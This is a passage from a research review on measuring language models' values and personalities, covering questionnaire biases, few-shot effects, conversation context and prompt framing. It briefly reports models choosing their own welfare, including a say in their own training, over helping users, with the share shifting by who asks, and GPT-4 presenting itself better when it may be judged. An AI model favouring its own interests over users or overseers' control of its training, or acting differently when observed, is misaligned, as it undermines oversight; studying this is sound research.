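The published counts fit a tendency to reject the option named in the question better than a bias toward the word "no". GPT-4o chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,129 times in the neutral English version, so it should have answered "no" about as often when asked whether it disagreed with that option, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. The neutral version may also have inflated the first option, because Braun didn't counterbalance the order.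 In either case, the models didn't simply agree with everything.

### Why a biased questionnaire can look reliable

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, ran a much larger test. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models 29 scales and tasks about personality and risk-taking, and compared the results with those of large human samples. They describe an answer x as follows:

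x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's true level of the trait, b is a bias towards one end of the scale and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for forward-worded items and −1 for reverse-worded ones. On a five-point scale, a person with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items. A model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both.

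If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages should have low reverse averages, so the two should correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation should be positive. Across five personality traits, it was between −0.69 and −0.82 for 20,993 people and between +0.61 and +0.81 for the models. Under this equation, ignoring noise, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation between respondents, where r is the correlation. That is 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for people.

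The correlations stayed positive even without the five models that gave the same number for every item. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the problem is broader than excessive agreement.

Such a bias can make a poor questionnaire look reliable. Psychologists often measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others:

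α = n r̄ / (1 + (n − 1) r̄)

Here n is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between them. Suppose the trait accounts for 10% of the variance in answers, bias for 50% and noise for 40%. If all ten items are forward-worded, the trait and the bias push answers in the same direction. Any two items then correlate at 0.6 and alpha is 0.94, which would normally count as excellent.

Now suppose five of the ten items are reverse-worded and the researcher rescores them so that a high number always means more of the trait. Two items worded in the same direction still correlate at 0.6, but the bias now lowers the correlation between items worded in opposite directions to 0.1 − 0.5, or −0.4. The average over all 45 pairs is about 0.04, and alpha falls to 0.32 for the same respondents.

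Meyer and colleagues found that the models' alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 when few or no items were reverse-worded. When the items were balanced, the average correlation between items fell to nearly zero and alpha was sometimes negative. Across the 29 scales and tasks, the share of reverse-worded items had a correlation of −0.95 with the average correlation between items for models, compared with −0.41 for people.

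The ten commercial models were on average about half as biased as the open ones, but the profiles of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus still differed substantially between forward and reverse items. High reliability on a questionnaire with only forward items is therefore weak evidence that a model has the trait.

The figure of 81% to 90% describes differences between models and doesn't mean that bias determines most of any one model's answer. If companies trained all their models to be equally agreeable, agreeableness would account for none of the variation between models, even though every model had the trait. Such training probably isn't the full explanation, since the models' estimated traits mostly clustered near the midpoint. The study covered personality and risk, so the size of the bias in value questionnaires is still unclear.

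### Format effects and differences between cultures

Whether a format effect matters depends partly on how large a difference the researcher wants to detect. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared format effects with differences between countries in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA at temperature 0. They reversed the scale in one test and asked for the text of the answer instead of its number in another.

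On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the study. On a four-point scale, moving about a third of a model's answers one step in the same direction produces a shift of that size. An apparent difference between two models' cultural leanings could therefore come entirely from the format.

The researchers also looked for preferences that the models didn't state directly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. Asking the models for reasons shifted the ratings most. Asking for separate scores instead of a comparison also changed the ratings, while changing the number of points on the scale had only small effects.

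The researchers also tested whether a few cultural traits predict the rest. They had the models answer a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension grouping hardly better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem applies to narrow surveys in general. Each model also answered for only 13 of the countries, which mixes differences between models with differences between countries.

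The third test examined whether prompts could make models answer like people from a particular country. With a standard persona prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the national averages as those averages were from each other. An optimised prompt with examples reduced this to 1.94 times. This comparison sets a strict standard, because any single respondent, human or model, can easily be further from a national average than two national averages are from each other. The test also concerns personas, so it has little bearing on default values.

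Khan and colleagues retested Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison. So the apparent ranking depends on the answer format, but this doesn't prove that the model values all lives equally, because it may have learned to choose the neutral answer to sensitive questions. The two studies also calculated their scores differently.

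Khan and colleagues accept that the answers may be stable in specific circumstances, and they don't conclude that such measurements are worthless. Didenko and colleagues offer a partial reply based on twenty models. They found that changes in role, topic, language and temperature sometimes moved scores by more than 20% of the scale but left the ranking of the models largely the same. If changes to the answer options also leave the ranking largely the same, it would be safer to claim that one model values leisure more than another than to say how much either of them values it.

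## What difference does it make to give no examples?

Leaving examples out of the prompt removes one source of bias, but it makes some models harder to test. If the researcher asks all the questions in one conversation, the model's earlier answers act as examples, which the researcher may not notice. Very little research directly compares a model's default value scores with and without examples, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

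### What examples tell a model

Suppose a researcher puts three answered questions before the question about leisure. These are about the importance of family, friends and work, and the answer to each is "1", for "very important". The model can infer from these examples that it should reply with a single digit, but another "1" would also continue the pattern. The examples also suggest a respondent who cares about many things and would probably value leisure too. If the model answers "1", the researcher can't tell how much the examples influenced that answer.

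Varying the answers in the examples solves only part of the problem. Examples that rate family "1" and religion "4" describe a secular family person, so they act as a weak persona. An example question unrelated to values, such as Shen and colleagues' question about which animal lives in the water, avoids this. But its correct answer still has a label, and the model may be more likely to choose that label in the next question.

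Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied such effects in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were base models. In one test, a small version of GPT-3 classified film reviews as positive or negative after a prompt with four labelled examples. Changing only the order of the examples could move its accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%.

Part of the reason was a bias towards the majority label, the answer that appears most often in the examples. When GPT-3 completed factual statements after four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the example answers, although only 24.7% should have. In a task with 14 topics, giving just one example lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated that example's topic.

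GPT-3 also favoured the last label in the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In the leisure example, both biases favour "1", since it is both the most frequent answer and the last one.

The third bias is towards common tokens, and leaving out the examples doesn't remove it. GPT-3 chose the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the texts were evenly divided between topics. When the prompt had no examples, the rate at which it chose each label had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the word was. Small models' preference for the letter "A" in surveys may have the same cause.

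### Correcting the bias with an empty question

Zhao and colleagues estimated these biases by replacing the test item with a content-free input such as "N/A". After one positive and one negative example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when 50% would have made more sense. They then divided each answer's probability for a real item by its probability for the content-free input, and chose the answer with the highest result. This raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

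For the leisure question, the calculation might look like this:

| Answer | Probability for "N/A" | Probability for leisure | Leisure divided by "N/A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Very important | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 2 Rather important | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 3 Not very important | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 4 Not at all important | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

The model's most likely answer is "1", but it is even more likely to answer "1" when the question is empty. After the correction, "2" is the most likely answer.

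The method also works without examples, but it is riskier for values than for film reviews. Zhao and colleagues could check that the correction made the answers more accurate, but there are no correct answers for checking a model's default values. The correction also assumes that an empty question should produce an even split. If a model really tends to rate most things in life as important, dividing by its answer to "N/A" could remove some of that tendency along with the bias.

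### Do examples still matter in newer models?

Instruction-tuned models depend less on examples to understand a task, and some evidence suggests that examples affect them less. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of whether models acting as judges favour their own replies, tested three tuned models with and without examples in the prompt. When examples were added, the rate at which a model's own reply won changed by 0.8 to 4 percentage points.

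Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested examples in a questionnaire. They showed six models the answers of three real employees, then asked them to answer as 100 other employees whose profiles they supplied. The researchers hoped that this would correct the models' habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. It had almost no effect:

| | Without examples | With three people's answers | Real employees |
|---|---|---|---|
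| Similarity to the human data (0–1) | 0.664 | 0.658 | – |
| Spread of one respondent's answers (standard deviation) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| Share of answers at the ends of the scale | 4% | 4% | 27% |
| Share of answers at the midpoint | 37% | 38% | 21% |

An explicit instruction to use the full scale and answer with natural variability did more. It raised the share of answers at the ends of the scale to 10% and the standard deviation to 0.99, but it also made the models somewhat more likely to agree. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the distortions are structural and that better prompts won't remove them. That may be right, but they tried only one set-up with examples. Real people's answers also vary, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen after three identical answers.

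Other studies have found clear effects. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) tested models on questions that people in the UK might ask about government services. Three example replies made the models' answers shorter, as intended, but the models also declined to answer more often and their average scores fell. If the same happened in a value survey, examples meant to produce tidy answers would also increase refusals.

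*Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that taught GPT-4 a standard of good and bad within the prompt. The researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and listed how many hours 100 people spent on it, with a grade for each person. In one version, people who spent more hours got better grades. GPT-4 could still report the average accurately, but it gave higher numbers when asked for the first number that came to mind. The researchers also told GPT-4 that glubbing was healthy, so the grades may not be the only cause.

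*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) finds that more examples help a model detect which values a text expresses. But that task has correct answers, which a model can learn from the examples. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) compares zero-shot and few-shot prompts on survey questions, but it aims to predict particular people's answers. None of these experiments measures how much examples change a model's own default on an item such as leisure.

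### The cost of leaving examples out

Without examples, a model is more likely to reply in a form that software can't score. Such replies can be rare with recent instruction-tuned models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used no examples in their main experiment, and 99.2% of the 22,291 calls that reached a model returned a complete set of valid answers. But they specified a strict output format, and their questions were about work. A model without a profile would probably refuse questions about abortion or immigration more often.

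Base models are harder to test without examples because they may not answer a bare question. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, asked models to choose between two actions in everyday dilemmas. They gave three examples to models without instruction tuning and none to the others, then compared the base and tuned versions of five models. This is practical, but any difference between the versions could come from the training, the examples or both.

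Testing the tuned model both with and without examples would help to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of tuning. Suppose a base model chooses honesty over loyalty 40% of the time with examples, and the tuned version does so 60% of the time without them. If the tuned version chooses honesty 50% of the time with the same examples, the two models differ by only 10 points under the same prompt, rather than 20. *Beyond the Surface* ran its comparison for this reason, since it too gave examples only to base models. Researchers with access to token probabilities can instead score the full text of each option, which needs no examples.

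### How a single conversation brings examples back

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to give a model a questionnaire: single-item, sequential and battery presentation. Single-item presentation starts a new conversation for every question. Sequential presentation asks the questions one after another in the same conversation, and a battery puts them all in one prompt. With the last two, the model's earlier answers are in its context when it writes the next one, so only the first question is zero-shot, and by the fiftieth the context contains 49 answered examples.

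In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, 120 statements about personality, either in separate conversations or in one session. The models' answers were usually more consistent in one session. When the researchers changed the order of the answer options, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same score in all three versions for 45% of the statements in separate conversations and for 91% in one session. But when they changed the instruction, its consistency fell from 53% in separate conversations to 33% in one session.

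To find out why, Sandhan and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 only its most recent answers and gradually increased the number. As the number grew, its responses became more like those from the full session, as they would if the earlier answers were working as examples. The session also changed the measured personality, most of all in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. A model that copies its early answers will also look consistent, so greater consistency is not a reason to trust the single session more.

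In a further test of how strong this influence can be, the researchers replaced every earlier answer in the conversation with "neither accurate nor inaccurate", which the models had chosen for only two or three of the 120 statements. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. This is a majority-label effect on questions without correct answers. It seems to conflict with the finding that models ignored three real people's answers, but unlike those examples, these were all the same and appeared to be the model's own. The models in this test are also older.

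Newer models also answer differently when researchers split up a questionnaire. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared a single prompt containing all 68 questions with three and with twelve separate prompts, using five models and 30 simulated employees. The average standardised difference from the single prompt ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 with three prompts, and from 0.28 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 1.26 (Llama 4 Maverick) with twelve. Chance alone would produce about 0.16 in samples of this size, so the smallest shifts are modest, but the largest is clearly real. The researchers hypothesise that a model may settle on a number early, such as "4" for positive statements, and keep using it for similar ones.

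If earlier answers influence later ones, a long questionnaire provides less information than the same number of independent answers. Suppose the answers to 57 items vary between sessions, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two items. Their average is then only as precise as the average of about five independent answers (57 / (1 + 56 × 0.2) ≈ 4.7). The researcher has to repeat the whole session to find out how much the result varies.

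Conversation length may also matter, even if the earlier turns contain no survey answers. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), simulated patients' questionnaire scores were very stable between separate conversations, but rose during a neutral dialogue of nine exchanges for four of the five models tested. *Stable Personas* (2026) found almost no change in self-reports between the sixth and eighteenth turns. Both studies used personas, so it's unclear which result applies better to default values.

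Batteries are still attractive because they run faster. Kreutner and colleagues simulated 10.8 million answers from participants in an American election survey, who had rated their feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100. With Llama 3.3 70B, a battery took about an hour and a half and single items took nearly three and a half hours. The battery also brought the distribution of answers about 8% closer to the human one. With Gemma 3 4B, single items came closest to the human distribution. Kreutner and colleagues recommend batteries as the starting point for studies with long personas, as long as researchers check the result against the other methods. That advice applies less to default values, because they needn't match human answers.

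### Do the answers within one session fit together?

Studies of how a model's answers fit together deliberately ask all the questions in a single session. In Schwartz's theory, 19 values form a circle in which neighbouring values, such as independence and novelty, tend to go together and those on opposite sides tend to conflict. *Do LLMs have consistent values?* tested six models for this pattern with a questionnaire of 57 items, three for each value. Each model received all 57 in one prompt, and the researchers repeated this 300 times for each type of prompt at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

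The researchers calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across sessions and used the correlations to map the values, placing closely related ones near each other. They then rotated the map to match one based on 53,472 people and added up the squared distances between matching points, so a score of 0 would be a perfect match. With a plain prompt, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.92. With a "value anchor", an instruction to answer as a person who holds a particular value, such as protecting the environment, they scored between 0.10 and 0.23.

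The value named in the anchor received the highest score, its neighbours on the circle also scored high, and those on the opposite side scored low, so different anchors produced different but coherent profiles. With the plain prompt, the answers either hardly varied between sessions or differed between items about the same value. The researchers conclude that models can't be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities.

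Contradictory answers to items about the same value are better evidence of incoherence than the poor match with the plain prompt. The human circle of values comes from differences between people, so a model that gave the same sensible answers in all 300 sessions would leave no differences to analyse. With Gemma 2 27B at T = 0, scores for some values never varied, so the researchers couldn't calculate the correlations.

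A profile can also resemble people's average answers and still lack this structure. Most combinations of model and prompt ranked the values much as people do, and Libovický likewise found that close agreement with average human answers doesn't guarantee human-like relationships between them. The anchor result is also a reason to be careful with examples when measuring default values. If naming one value can shift the scores of the other 18, an example that rates the environment "very important" could plausibly influence many answers beyond the next one.

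## Is a neutral prompt free of context?

Leaving out personas and examples removes some influences on a model's answer, but the bare question that remains is still a context. Researchers nonetheless often treat the answer as what the model favours when nothing is influencing it. Bare questions are also unusual, because people rarely send a chatbot a survey item and ask for a single digit. They ask for an essay, a travel plan or advice, and choices that involve values come up along the way. A model that rates leisure "rather important" in answer to a bare question may treat it differently when writing a magazine article or planning someone's week.

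### What a bare question may suggest to a model

A question without context can still resemble something in the model's training data. Economists at the US Federal Reserve and Stanford found signs of this in *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), which asked ten open models to make economic decisions, such as dividing money between themselves and another party. Most models offered close to an even split, although they could have kept everything. When the researchers presented the same decision as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. Switching from the first to the third person also changed the results.

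The models' written reasoning often referred to well-known results in economics, so some of the fairness in the plain version may come from the models recognising a famous experiment. Cook and colleagues also cite Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone might judge its answers. A page of numbered survey questions could easily have the same effect.

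However, the currency version doesn't show that the even split was fake. Nobody expects a person changing money to give half of it away, so the new framing arguably makes it a different question. Most research on context has the same problem.

### An early test with unrelated conversations

One way to address this is to add a context that shouldn't affect the answers. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stick to your Role!* with 21 models, mostly from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Each model first had a short conversation with a second copy of itself, which played a human user and opened with a request about grammar, chess, history, a poem or a joke. The model then answered an item from the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

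The researchers ranked ten values by their scores after each conversation and correlated the rankings between topics. Without a persona, the correlation was 0.84 for the instruction-tuned Mixtral model and 0.73 for the largest Qwen model, but only 0.17 for the largest Llama 2 base model. A study that followed people from age 20 to 28 found a correlation of 0.59. Asking a model for a joke should change its value ranking far less than eight years of adult life change a person's, so the low correlations are striking.

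Some of the instability may come from random sampling, because the models ran at their default settings. The models are also old, and every instruction-tuned model was more stable than its base version, so current models may well be more stable. Kovač and colleagues' criticism of the method is less dated. They argue that asking many questions in one minimal context reveals little about how a model will behave in use, and that researchers should also ask the same questions in many contexts.

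### The same choice in five tasks

Trhlik and colleagues did this on a much larger scale, with more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. They tested two Llama 3 models, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each model the same pairs with a neutral prompt and in four deployment contexts: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a script for a vlog (a video diary).

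A line at the top of the prompt set the task, for example "You are writing a reddit post." A second line, after the two options, told the model to write the text and state its preference. The neutral prompt only asked which option the model preferred. In every condition the model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing, and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders.

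In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people, and two were about democracy and life expectancy, which have published measures. The researchers compared each model's choices on each question between every pair of contexts, for 300 comparisons in total. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them (40% for the subjective questions and 31% for the objective ones). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the smaller Llama model was the least sensitive, with 15.

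The researchers ran two controls on the larger Llama model to test whether any change to the prompt would have had this effect. Rewording the two added lines changed the model's choices significantly in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%). Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%), about the rate expected by chance at the threshold they used. Changing the context changed the choices significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%).

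The shifts also had a direction. Kerche and colleagues (2026) had concluded from 20 million comparisons that GPT-4o-mini systematically favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues measured this bias by subtracting the average rank of the seven northern countries in their list from that of the eight southern ones. The gap is 7.5 if every northern country ranks above every southern one and 0 if neither group has an advantage. All five models leaned further north with the neutral prompt than they did on average, and further south when they wrote a vlog. The table shows the gap on subjective questions for the larger Llama model:

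| Context | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A study would report a clear preference for northern countries if it used only the neutral prompt, and a weak preference if it used only the vlog prompt.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the neutral prompt is one framing among several, not a baseline. They also point to the text the models wrote before choosing, which had a distinct style when the neutral prompt left out the task. It was formal, like a school essay, and contained more hedged language than in any other context. The models also settled on a winner later than they did in news articles.

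The stronger claim that the neutral prompt is often an outlier has less support. In the table, four of the contexts give fairly similar results, and the vlog differs from them. The vlog is also the only task that makes the model speak as the user, which makes it similar to a persona. The neutral prompt can give typical results without being a better guide to the model's real preferences than the other contexts.

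### How large are the shifts?

The 37% is the share of comparisons in which the researchers could detect a difference, not the share of answers that changed. It depends on how many answers they collected and how noisy those answers were. In another of their experiments, the larger Llama model had to choose immediately, without writing anything first. The number of significant comparisons rose from 22 to 41 out of 60, but the North–South gap varied less between contexts, by about 1.3 positions instead of about 2. The answers had become more consistent, so smaller differences were easier to detect.

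Life expectancy is the clearest case. Without the written reasoning, the model's choices differed significantly in nine of the ten pairs of contexts. Every northern country still ranked above every southern one in all five contexts, so only the order within the northern and southern groups can have changed.

Changes in rank show the size of the effect more clearly. For the larger Llama model, changing the context moved a country by an average of about one position out of 15 on the subjective questions, and by at most six. Rewording the prompt moved it by an average of 0.36 positions, but that average includes the two objective questions, on which little changes, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the difference. On the subjective questions alone, the average correlation between rankings was about 0.98 for the two wordings and 0.92 for the different contexts. The effect of context is modest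 but clearly larger than that of this rewording.

The rewording was very light, however. For example, "You are writing a reddit post" became "You are composing a reddit post". Faulborn and colleagues found much larger effects when they replaced one plain instruction with another, such as "give your opinion" with "please respond". The control shows that swapping a few synonyms affects the results less than changing the task, but not that all neutral prompts would give similar results. Nobody ran the control on Claude, the model whose results varied most with context.

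Context may have a smaller effect outside forced choices. Trhlik and colleagues also had nine models write texts on 100 topics in five contexts and scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' ranking on each trait changed between contexts, but their scores were so close that small differences could change the ranking. The median difference was 0.3 percentage points.

### Utilities and the choice of zero

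The second experiment tested Mazeika and colleagues' claim that models have coherent utilities. It used 50 outcomes, such as receiving $10,000, saving 100 dogs from death, preventing one death in Europe, and a nuclear war. The models chose between every pair of outcomes, and the researchers used the choices to calculate a utility for each outcome in each context.

Rankings from different contexts had an average pairwise correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Both can be true because the list contains extremes, such as a nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which will rank near the bottom and the top in almost any context. They keep the correlation high even if the outcomes in between change places. Outcomes moved by an average of 2.5 places out of 50. Those about animals and human life moved most, and those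 about world events moved least.

Each outcome also had ten chances to count toward the 60.8%, one for each pair of contexts. Of all the individual comparisons, 21.9% were significant. The neutral prompt's ranking differed from those of the news, school and vlog prompts by about 2.4 places on average, while those three differed from each other by about 2.0. The Reddit ranking was the most unusual. So the neutral prompt again differed only somewhat from the rest.

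A researcher might read a model's utilities as exchange rates, so that if its utility for one outcome is twice its utility for another, the model would trade two of the second for one of the first. Trhlik and colleagues calculated such ratios in all five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest.

A ratio of utilities depends on where zero is, which the choices themselves don't determine. The researchers gave the outcome "no change" a utility of 0 in every context. This is a natural choice, but it means that a shift in the model's view of "no change" alters the ratios of other outcomes. Suppose a model has these utilities in two contexts:

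| Outcome | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| 100 dogs saved | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| One death prevented | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Ratio of death prevented to dogs saved | 2 | 3 |

In both contexts, preventing a death is one unit above saving the dogs, so with the same amount of random variation the model would choose between them in the same proportions. The ratio has still risen from 2 to 3, only because "no change" has become more attractive compared with both. Something similar may have happened in the experiment, since Mistral strongly disfavoured "no change" in the Reddit context.

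Ratios also become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If an outcome's utility falls from 0.10 to 0.01, any ratio with that utility as the denominator grows tenfold, although the model's choices would hardly change. This probably explains why the shift was at least 38-fold, on average across models, for the most extreme 5% of pairs. Comparing the largest and smallest of five values also exaggerates the typical change. Between two contexts, the median pair changed by a factor of 1.55 on average. The controls for wording and temperature covered only the country rankings, so it's unclear how much the ratios would vary between two neutral prompts.

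The figure of 2.47 is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's values change. But the same problem affects any fixed exchange rate between, for example, dogs and human lives, so the conclusion that such a rate is not a stable property of the model is still well supported.

### When should the answer change?

A model's answer can reasonably change with the task. A travel vlogger and a student writing an essay have different reasons to praise a country, so a model that picks Brazil for one and Switzerland for the other may be doing both tasks well. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changed the models' preferences or only their estimate of what the user wanted to read.

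Other changes are harder to defend. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death, for six of the seven world regions where that death might occur. It did so for two regions in the vlog and none in the other three contexts, and nothing about a school essay seems to justify that difference.

Relevant details are easier to identify in moral dilemmas. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took 302 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice and added details that affect people's judgement. Some versions stated the good that would come of breaking a moral rule. Others described the victims' suffering vividly or replaced strangers with someone close, so that kidnapped hostages became "your family". The available actions stayed the same.

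The researchers gave the dilemmas to 22 models, with the same question forms and sampling as in the original MoralChoice study. They measured the effect of a detail v as a simple difference:

shift = p(break the rule | dilemma with v) − p(break the rule | original dilemma)

Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. The models that kept to the rules most firmly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so a model's default score gave little indication of how far the added details would move it.

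Sauter and Schirmer also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. The participants' answers shifted by 12.2 points when the dilemma involved someone close, 10.5 when it described suffering and 8.3 when it spelled out the benefits. These shifts are about as large as the models', so a model whose answers never changed would be less like people. Unlike people, most models shifted most when the benefits were spelled out. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor predictor of whether it reacted to the details as they did. OpenHermes, a small model based on Mistral, matched people in only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts were fairly similar to theirs for two of the three kinds of detail. These comparisons are rough because they cover only 20 dilemmas.

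All the added details give reasons to break the rule, so one would expect a careful reader to shift in that direction. The study didn't test irrelevant details, such as the colour of the hostages' clothes, or extra reasons to keep the rule. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the shift was a response to the reasons and how much came from the text being longer and more dramatic.

### Who is asking, and why

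The answer can also depend on who is asking. Anthropic tested this for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The model chose between two situations at a time. In one, Anthropic made a change the model had suggested for its own welfare, such as giving it a say in its own training. In the other, the model helped in a minor way, for example by saving a user several hours of work.

The company asked the question plainly, then with an introduction saying that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and then with a note that models may undervalue their own welfare because of their training. The table shows how often each model chose its own welfare:

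| Model | Plain question | From the welfare team | With the note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

(One passage of the system card swaps the figures of 83% and 91% for Mythos Preview, but another passage and the results for the other models support the order shown here.)

The note is practically an argument for one of the answers, so its effect isn't surprising. The introduction only identifies who is asking, yet it moved two of the models by 24 and 33 points. By contrast, when Anthropic asked Mythos Preview each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, only 8% of the answers differed from the model's usual choice. A researcher who tested only paraphrases would have considered this preference very stable.

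The three models ranked in the same order in every version, which supports comparing models under one fixed prompt. But the gaps between them varied. Opus led Sonnet by 7 points with the plain question and by 35 points when the welfare team asked.

Context also has a limited effect on these answers. When the alternative was refusing a request that would cause someone minor harm, Mythos Preview chose its own welfare only 12% of the time, even when the welfare team asked. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly that each model's answers vary around a stable core, and that prompts shift them in systematic ways. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, across 625 scenarios, and placed the answers on the same ten value scales as those of about 95,000 people. In a table of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the people of any one country.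 That is an easy standard to meet, however, because a country has many different people and each model is only one respondent.

### System prompts and language

A model may receive more than the question a researcher types. Chat applications commonly add the provider's own system message, or system prompt, which users usually can't see. Researchers can avoid this by using the developer interface and leaving the system message empty, but most people never use a model that way. Won and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered differently through subscription software than through the developer interface, and hidden instructions may have been one of the reasons.

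Some studies can't leave the system message empty. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which measured how much conversations with models change people's political views, aimed to test the models in their default configuration. It still used a one-line system message telling the model not to reveal its name or company, because participants' opinions of a brand could have affected the results. Even a line like this may affect a model's answers, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed more than a fifth of models' moral verdicts just by moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message.

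Every prompt is also written in a particular language, which is part of its context. Trhlik and colleagues worked only in English, as many studies do. Translating an item, like paraphrasing it, can slightly change its meaning. The language may also lead a model to draw on different parts of its training data or to answer as if for a different reader.

Records of real conversations suggest that the values models express vary with language, though such records are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. Anthropic (2026) had a Claude model label 339 values in users' conversations with Claude and summarised the results on four scales, one of which runs from deference to caution. According to The Decoder (2026), the study covered 309,815 conversations from May 2026 and found systematic differences between languages and between Claude models. But the four scales captured only about 15% of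 the variation that remained after accounting for the task, the topic and the user's own values. The labelling model may also have judged some languages differently from others. Anthropic tested for this but couldn't fully rule it out.

An earlier Anthropic study of Claude 3 and 3.5 (Huang et al., 2025, *Values in the Wild*) found that some values, such as transparency, appeared consistently across contexts, while many others were specific to certain situations. Language doesn't always make a difference either. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, the answers given without a persona were almost equally close to the American end of the scale in English and Arabic.

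## Do the answers match what models choose and write elsewhere?

If a model's short answer reveals something it values, the same value should affect its choices, its longer texts and the actions it takes for users. For example, a model that rates leisure "very important" should tend to keep some evenings free when it plans someone's week. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, and notes that people's stated preferences often differ from their choices.

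Agreement between formats is different from prediction of behaviour, though the two are easily confused. If every model ranks kindness above power in both a questionnaire and a set of dilemmas, the formats agree, but the questionnaire can't be used to predict which of two models will act more kindly. A questionnaire can also predict behaviour without matching it closely, for example if a model rates every value too highly but still chooses whichever it rated highest. Most studies test agreement, and the "behaviour" in them is usually another written answer.

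### The same situations in several formats

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models, 20 instruction-tuned and 15 base, on the same 5,144 situations. The situations come from four datasets, including MoralChoice and DailyDilemmas, and each has two or five ready-made responses. The models answered each prompt once, at temperature 0.

| Format | What the model does |
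|---|---|
| Rating | Sees one response at a time and says how similar it is to its own thoughts, on a six-point scale |
| Conflict choice | Sees two responses, in both orders, and picks the one closer to what it would do or endorse |
| Free answer | Sees no responses and briefly writes what should be done and why |
| Own-answer choice | Chooses between its free answer and each ready-made response, in both orders |

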